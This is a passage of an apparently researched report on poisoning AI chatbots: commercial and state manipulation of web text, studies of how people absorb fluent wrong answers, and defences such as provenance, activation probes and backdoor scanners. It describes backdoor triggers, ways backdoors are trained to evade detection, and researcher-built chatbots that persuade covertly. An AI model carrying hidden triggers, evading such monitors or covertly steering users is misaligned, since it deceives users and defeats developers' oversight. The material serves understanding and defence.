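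Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations, though this guarantee is a sales claim rather than a measured result. The founder of one company said that businesses all hope their rivals will avoid AI poisoning while doing it themselves. Nestaas and colleagues found the same prisoner's dilemma in their experiments with search chatbots. Interest extends beyond China. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that researchers had influenced chatbots' answers by manipulating public web pages.

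Governments can buy the same services. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published about a hundred pro-Israel reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The article warns that once chatbots take in such material, it becomes part of their training data, where nobody can trace it. That could happen, but it is far from automatic, because developers' filters discard most web pages. The article does not measure the site's effect on any chatbot's answers.

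### Pranks and protest

Some people poison AI as a joke or a protest. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Members posted an invented story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. For some time afterwards, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo presented this as fact to people who asked whether he was dead. The mistake has apparently since been corrected.

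The search summary probably retrieved the story from current web pages, as such summaries normally do, although AdNews says that the language model "absorbed" it, which suggests training. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire, and anyone who read them in full would probably agree. But the summary left out the absurd details and kept the death and the date. This was a semantic attack, but it is not known to have been a cognitive attack, because there is no report that anyone acted on the answer.

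Poison Fountain, a more ambitious project that started in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed faulty computer code to the crawlers that collect training data, as Landymore (2026) explains in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

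Those are the project's aims, and Landymore reports no effect on any model. Landymore also notes that it was unclear how many website owners would take part or whether AI companies would easily filter the code out. To demonstrate an effect, someone would have to find the code in a training set and compare models trained with and without it. The project's goal also differs from planting a fluent falsehood. Enough code errors to make a model generally worse would lower its scores on programming tests, which its developer would be checking.

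By August, people were talking about a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that the movement hopes chatbots will become too frustrating to trust, and warns of collateral damage. An unreliable answer about a medicine would harm the patient who relied on it at least as much as the company whose chatbot gave it.

### Official warnings

On 5 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, published a notice about contaminated training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports the notice's claim that harmful output can rise by 11.2 percent if 0.01 percent of the training text is false. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, adds that 0.001 percent of false text raises harmful output by 7.2 percent. Both articles attribute the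 figures to research without naming a study.

The likely source is the New York University experiment on medical misinformation, in which over 7 percent of answers at the same 0.001 percent dose contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. The match is close but unconfirmed. If it is right, the Chinese reports presented a share of answers as an increase. They also presented a result about medical questions, from small models built for the experiment, as a general statement about AI. Either way, the figure does not measure how much false text is in the training data of any chatbot in use.

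Besides attacks, the notice covered biased or low-quality data that developers collect by accident, and "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one AI system becomes training data for the next. Zou also quotes Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing, who cites a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. Zou does not name that study either.

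Zhang's examples of malicious poisoning include content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values", such as separatist text about Tibet. By that definition, a model could be poisoned even if its output contained nothing false. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party has added "AI poisoning", which is also a real problem for consumers, to its older vocabulary of ideological threats. In December 2025 the ministry also warned about models with a systematic bias towards Western views.

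The ministry returned to the subject in April 2026 with a notice exposing a covert trade in AI poisoning. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, in the Chinese newsletter datayuan, says the notice accused hostile foreign forces of using GEO to spread rumours. The article's definition of poisoning covers retrieval as well as training and fine-tuning. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the trade injects false data and backdoors into large models. But the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and the advertisers CCTV had filmed a month earlier were filling the web with material for chatbots to find.

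Western officials have mostly warned about what could happen. In testimony to a US commission on China in April 2026, Staheli (2026) described a hypothetical attacker who planted biased posts where a developer was likely to collect them. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Its evidence is the 250-document experiment, which involved no deployed system.

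### State media in training data

The strongest evidence that political text reaches deployed models through training comes from research on ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

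The researchers then tested whether commercial models had learned text from state media. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models produced the other half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the web in general. Messing, a co-author of the paper, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed the phrases substantially more often. A model that can finish a distinctive phrase was probably trained on it, although the phrase may have come from a site that copied it.

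The team gave Llama-2-13b additional pretraining on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Commercial models show a similar slant. Nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which system had produced them, and in 75.3 percent of comparisons they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to a government in the local language where the press was less free, though the researchers note that this last result is a correlation.

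This work comes closer than anything published about Pravda to demonstrating an effect of training, but it doesn't demonstrate data poisoning. Governments produced state media for their own citizens long before chatbots existed, and Waight and colleagues do not claim that anyone planted it to change a model. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the model had come to prefer a particular false statement to a true one. They do conclude that states now have more reason to use their control of the media to change models.

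There is good evidence that the Pravda network has tried to reach AI systems, and it has at least one possible path into their training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used the network's sites as sources, and most developers train on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data, citing the French exposure of Portal Kombat as a reason. This precaution does not show that the propaganda would have changed the model's answers. A developer with a large collection of web text could test that by searching it for the network's articles, then training two small models, one with the articles and one without.

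## How people respond to fluent wrong answers

Even if training on the Pravda network's articles made a model repeat their claims, that wouldn't show whether users believed the claims or acted on them, as a cognitive attack requires. Many researchers have studied how people respond to false statements and to bad advice from computers. But in almost all the experiments with AI, they produced the wrong or slanted output by instructing a model, editing its answers or attributing the output to an AI that didn't exist. Few used a poisoned model, so anyone describing the full chain from planted text to human decision has to infer most of it from separate studies.

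### Ease and repetition

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and some in hard-to-read yellow. After one reading, people judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were actually true. Rhyme can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review, lists an experiment in which people rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme.

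Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth because the two often go together. A poisoned model that stays fluent breaks that link. However, these experiments varied ink and rhyme, which are very different from a chatbot's well-organised paragraph. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people rely more on AI, but found no study that tested this directly.

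Repetition also makes statements easier to process. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics and sports in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and people became more confident that these were true, whether or not they were. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

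Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as, roughly,

g = (average truth rating of repeated statements − average rating of new ones) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings.

The estimated effect size was g = 0.37 after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of repeated statements would be rated above the average new one, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

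Repetition has a small but persistent effect on belief. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found it in 567 people whether the repetition came immediately or after a day, a week or a month. Hassan and Barber repeated some statements up to 27 times, and belief kept rising. Knowing the subject offers little protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives one example. But Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. Most people would presumably still reject the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, but repetition might make them more likely to believe a plausible wrong dose for an unfamiliar medicine.

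Labelling a statement "false" has eliminated the effect, while labelling it "disputed" made little difference. But nobody can label a poisoned answer before someone has identified it. Asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first read it may also help, and chatbot users could make that judgment without knowing that an answer was poisoned.

### After the correction

If the developer later finds the falsehood and fixes the model, people who read the old answers still remember them. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, described in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, people read a news report that blamed a warehouse fire on carelessly stored flammable materials and later retracted this claim. Readers acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the claim when they answered questions about the fire, which is known as the continued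 influence effect.

Researchers usually compare people who read the false cause and a correction, people who read it without a correction, and people who never read it. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically reduces reliance on the falsehood, but often not to the level of people who never read it. One explanation is that people recall the false cause but not its correction. Another is that a retraction leaves the event unexplained, and people prefer a wrong explanation to none.

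If the second explanation is right, a false cause should be harder to correct than an isolated fact. *Did he or didn't he?* offers some support. It reports mixed evidence that retracted claims about a person keep affecting what others think of them. The evidence may be mixed because such claims often don't fit into a connected story. The false account of arson in Australia, which poisoned models picked up from Facebook posts, explains an event, so it might be more likely to persist than a wrong atomic number.

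Advance warnings have had mixed results here too. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that people can keep using misinformation even after a warning that it tends to persist, but *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that "inoculation", which prepares people beforehand to resist misleading claims, reduced the effect. All these experiments test corrections under favorable conditions, because everyone in the corrected group reads the correction. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, may fix an answer without telling the people who received the old one.

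### Doctors with bad advice

People often follow a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

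| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The run of good suggestions imitates a poisoned model fairly well, since such a model might answer a doctor's questions correctly for months before the poisoned topic comes up. The 30 percent error rate after the first ten suggestions is much less realistic.

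*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, which calls the problem a "fluency trap".

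Doctors who received the errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, against 90.5 percent. These averages include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors did no harm in those, the fall in the other three was

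2 × (90.5 − 76.1) ≈ 29 percentage points.

Both studies compared wrong advice with right advice, and neither included doctors working alone. Part of each gap may therefore come from the help that the misled doctors didn't get, rather than from harm done by the errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included an unassisted group, though not of doctors. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells, which is easy to see. Those helped by an AI with a consistent bias made more errors than those without help, even though some had been warned about AI errors. In earlier work by the same researchers, people kept making the AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help, so withdrawing a faulty system may not undo what its users have learned from it.

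However, people often keep their own answer when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed.

### Slanted writing assistants and the value of warnings

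Unlike a diagnosis, an opinion can't be marked right or wrong. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether a slanted autocomplete tool could change opinions without arguing with anyone. Dolan (2026) describes the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote alone. The roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. A third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

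The second experiment measured 1,097 people's views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking weeks before they used the tool. Their views again moved towards the tool's bias. Most people thought the tool was reasonable and balanced, and telling them about its bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The experiments measured opinions shortly after writing, so the change may not have lasted.

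Warnings have worked better elsewhere, and the differences are informative.

- Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as AI-generated had no effect on its persuasiveness, even though most people believed the label.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. One warning said that its training data leaned towards the opposing party.
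- Vicente and Matute found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions after reading how often the AI was wrong than after reading how often it was right, although the two figures carried the same information.
- In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light rating each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

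Knowing that a text came from an AI gives a reader no particular reason to doubt it. A traffic light on a single recommendation shows a doctor where to look, which may be why it helped, although the trial didn't test the light separately from the general accuracy figure. The colours were based on the average rating from three other language models, so a poisoned answer could get a green light if those models had learned the same falsehood.

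### Open and covert persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

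The AI seems to have won by producing more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had been coached on its methods.

The most worrying result for poisoning is that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also couldn't tell how much was wrong, even though they were reading about public policy, which many presumably knew something about. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (r = 0.05), whereas perfect detection would give a correlation near 1.

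Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

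| What the AI did | When researchers measured it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly for a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Immediately | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale |
| The same conversations | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points |
| Argued openly about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | Immediately | 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question |
| Argued covertly for eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | At the end of the eight weeks | 1 percentage point on the same question |

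In one study, points measure average movement along a scale, and in the other, they measure the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for. The 1-point covert effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36.

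Much of the difference comes from exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share gives an estimate for the people the arguments reached:

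0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest it would be near its peak. A covert argument might have been weeks old by the time its effect was measured. Among people whose last chance for the subject to come up was within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that figure as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

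The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. The experiment on basic income suggests this is because people rarely give a chatbot the chance to persuade them.

### An opinion and an unfamiliar fact

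A poisoned fact may have more effect than the chatbot in the covert experiment, which had little. That chatbot had to wait for an opportunity to persuade, and then it argued against something the person already thought. Someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take gives it that opportunity, wants an answer and may have no view to defend. A number given in reply to a question also doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

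People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone debated a language model, but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. They would have even less basis for arguing about an unfamiliar fact.

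*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing how people respond when they have no prior view. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation substantially changed average belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People persuaded of the theory reported more trust in AI than people persuaded against it. Later corrections reversed the false belief, a more encouraging result than that of the warehouse fire study. The misleading conversations also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, so changing their beliefs didn't necessarily change their behaviour.

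Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion worked no better on people with mild opinions about basic income than on people with strong ones, which is evidence against giving prior views too much weight. The radiologists also followed wrong suggestions, despite having plenty of relevant knowledge. How people respond may depend more on whether they asked the question than on whether they already had an answer.

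The two kinds of influence also differ in how many people they reach. For a poisoned fact,

people affected = users × P(asks) × P(gets the false answer) × P(acts on it).

In a hypothetical group of one million users, 1,000 ask about a certain medicine, the model gives 500 of them the wrong dose, and 100 take it. A shift of one percentage point in opinion on basic income among the same million would involve 10,000 people. A large enough poll could detect the opinion shift but not the 100 wrong doses, each of which might seriously harm the patient.

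## How defending a model differs from securing software

A chatbot that gives 500 people the wrong dose of a medicine may be working as its developer built it. After a break-in, a security team looks for evidence such as a stolen password, an altered file or a connection to an unfamiliar server. Poisoning may leave no such evidence, because the false text arrived with the true text in the training data and the attacker never entered the developer's computers.

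| Stage | Software intrusion | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker needs a flaw, a stolen password or an insider | The attacker may only need to publish text that a developer collects |
| Signs of compromise | Altered files, strange processes, odd network traffic | Wrong answers on one subject, from files that match the developer's own |
| Testing | Testers can read the code | Testers cannot read the weights and have to guess the subject or the trigger |
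| Repair | Fix the flaw and reinstall a clean copy | Retrain or correct the model; for retrieval, remove the document or tool |
| Attribution | Malware, logs and servers | Text that almost anyone could have written |

### Entry

Companies keep intruders out of their software by fixing flaws and restricting access. Neither stops a crawler from collecting a false web page as training data, so a model's developer also has to decide which data to trust.

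Official advice relies heavily on provenance. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, organisations should record how they obtained, processed and changed their data, and log changes in a signed ledger that lets staff add entries but not alter old ones. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), lists screening outside data for "malicious and inaccurate material" among the recommended precautions. But nine of the ten main measures in ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025), including encryption, access controls and secure deletion, would apply equally to a payroll database. The other measure, using trusted, reliable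 and accurate sources, is the only one that concerns whether the data is true.

More recent guidance deals with models more directly. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* on 6 March 2026, with the backing of agencies from eight countries. The guidance tells organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it, and to keep a register of approved model versions. It also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the data, models and software that make up a system.

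A digital signature protects a dataset or model on its way from publisher to user. The publisher signs the file's hash, or fingerprint, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change to even one letter of a dataset or one weight of a model. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a developer who looked for the signature would have rejected PoisonGPT, Mithril Security's altered copy of one of them.

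Users can sometimes also check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and seeing whether the result is identical. The eight-country guidance suggests such "reproducible builds" for models too. For a large language model, this would mean repeating the training run, which few users could afford. Even then, chips may carry out the calculations in a slightly different order the second time, which can change the weights enough for an untampered copy to fail the check.

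In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters for removing poisoned examples from fine-tuning data. One flagged examples containing words that were unusually common compared with an ordinary dataset. The other had a language model read 1,000 examples, note any suspicious themes and remove everything that matched. Both caught all the poisoned examples in a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. The word filter removed no clean examples from that dataset, and the language model removed 6 percent. On a dataset without any poison, they removed 3.6 and 7.8 percent, respectively. At those rates, a developer with 52,000 good examples would lose about 1,900 or 4,100.

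Detecting subtler poison required more advance knowledge of the attack. In one dataset, the word filter caught none of the poison, even when adapted to the attack, while the language model caught all of it when given a full description of what to look for. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack has no such description. None of the 11 data-level defences the researchers tried stopped Phantom Transfer, the new attack in the study.

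Tools need a different check. A company can read a tool's description before connecting it and then "pin" the approved version, so that the application stores a fingerprint of the description and refuses to load the tool if the fingerprint changes. This addresses Willison's point that a provider can alter a tool after the user has approved it. Pinning doesn't help if a currency service returns a wrong exchange rate, because the rate is supposed to change while the description stays the same. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises guidance from May 2026 that recommends starting AI agents on lower-risk tasks. That limits the damage from a bad tool even if nobody notices the problem.

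### Signs of compromise

Security companies share lists of known malicious files and servers, so an attack on one firm helps others recognise the next. Some attacks on models leave evidence of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights. The code runs when somebody loads the model, and malware scanners can look for it. A backdoor in the weights isn't code, and the model runs the same calculations as any other, so the only outward sign is what the model writes.

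The most direct way to catch a false answer is to compare it with a trusted source, as the New York University team did with its database of medical facts. Their check caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, and about one in five of its alarms was false. It needs no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of the attack, but it works only if the database contains the relevant fact. It also can't distinguish poisoning from an ordinary mistake, but the same false answer is equally dangerous to a patient in either case.

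Where no such source exists, the eight-country guidance suggests training several models on different data and looking for one whose outputs differ from the rest. This costs several times as much as training one model. It also assumes that only some of the datasets are poisoned, but a false statement in a Wikipedia snapshot could end up in all of them and lead every model to give the same false answer.

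Anyone who has the weights can also monitor a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in 2024 with a backdoored model like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They took two contrasting sets of prompts, neither of which contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. In simplified form, the method is

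direction = average activation on one set − average activation on the other,

score(x) = activation on prompt x · direction,

where the dot means the same as in the retrieval formula. The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not.

This kind of monitor, called a probe, raises an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can protect a model in use but can't show in advance that the model is clean. It is also unlikely to detect a falsehood that needs no trigger, because a model that has learned Berlin as the capital of France may process a question about France's capital like any other question about capitals.

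### Testing a model before use

Testers who suspect that a program has been tampered with can read its source code line by line. They can't read a model's weights this way, so they look for statistical oddities or try to provoke the bad behaviour. TrojAI, a programme on this problem run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began work in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches. Weight analysis searches the weights for anomalies without running the model, which is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing power. For large language models, they conclude that the number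 of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Twelve days after that report, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without searching all possible inputs. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to output fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token works. A hidden password in ordinary software usually has to be exact, so the model is easier to test in this respect.

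Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, took another approach. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. For each new prompt x, one version of the test computes

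score(x) = the sum, over all layers, of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations),

where cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. In one example, a backdoored model quoted Lord Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, which would have given a tester a strong hint. The researchers had, however, specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

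The largest collection of test cases is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026), with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* assumes that a tester has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest search inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and trigger by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

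| Method | What the tester needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation test by Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights and a clean reference model | Trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in all eight backdoored models | About 5% of ordinary prompts pass the threshold by design |
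| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the unwanted behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the behaviour |

The scanner's record is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Even a small false-alarm rate matters on a public site with many models. If 10 of 10,000 models were poisoned, a scanner that caught 88 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would find about 9 poisoned models and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, so it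 may be less reliable at detecting a model trained to give slanted opinions, which can be worded in many ways.

The token search in *ToxScreen* had a big advantage over any real tester, because its list of 24,000 tokens already contained the trigger and it inserted each token where the trigger had appeared in training. Even so, it required about 3.6 million answers per model. Covering every pair of those tokens would require testing 576 million candidates. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, rather than starting from a list, never recovered the real one. They found strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

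To separate those false hits from real triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how tightly the model's refusals (or another relevant behaviour) tied its input to particular weights. They then took the ratio

ρ = strength of the link with the candidate token ÷ strength without it.

Planted triggers tended to weaken the link more than jailbreak strings did. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false hits and almost none of the triggers. The paper's description of the method also gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the right value for an unfamiliar model is uncertain.

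An attacker might train a backdoor to escape detection. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this against their own test, the Harry Potter backdoor activated on at most 48 percent of the prompts meant to trigger it, down from 100 percent. The best-hidden version fell to 86th in the ranking but activated only 13 percent of the time. They tried this with one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

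These methods are much less useful against poisoning that needs no special trigger. The activation test depends on ordinary prompts not setting off the behaviour. If they do, the clean model learns to imitate it and the difference disappears. Results were already weak for politically sensitive questions about China, where DeepSeek scored only 0.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, below the threshold of 1.645, although Qwen2.5 scored 5.0.

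One attack in *ToxScreen* closely resembles the trigger-free slant that Yan and colleagues planted. The attacked models spoke negatively about a famous person in 55 to 100 percent of answers to questions about that person, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search over tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects who the target is. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar trouble finding triggers defined by meaning, such as a future date. Starting from the known bad behaviour, they could work out the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

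Hughes and colleagues found another possible sign of poisoning in TruthfulQA scores, which changed by up to 10 percentage points in some poisoned models while scores on three other benchmarks stayed close to normal. Training a model to comply with harmful requests lowered its TruthfulQA score, and training it to be negative raised it. They suggest that testers could watch for such changes, but they measured the changes against matched clean models, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have. In *Layer of Truth*, poisoning barely changed TruthfulQA scores.

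Most of these tests are also unavailable to a company that only rents a chatbot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that defences applied after training generally assume full access to the model and a small set of clean data. A customer without that access can't scan the weights, but it can check the model's answers on the subjects that matter most to it.

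### Repair

After an intrusion, a company can fix the flaw, reinstall its software from a clean copy and change its passwords. Removing a false document from a retrieval library or disconnecting a bad tool is about as easy, if the company also deletes any stored copies and saved memories.

When the poison is in the weights, the most thorough remedy is to delete the bad data and train again. The cost depends on where the poison entered. By a common rule of thumb,

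training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

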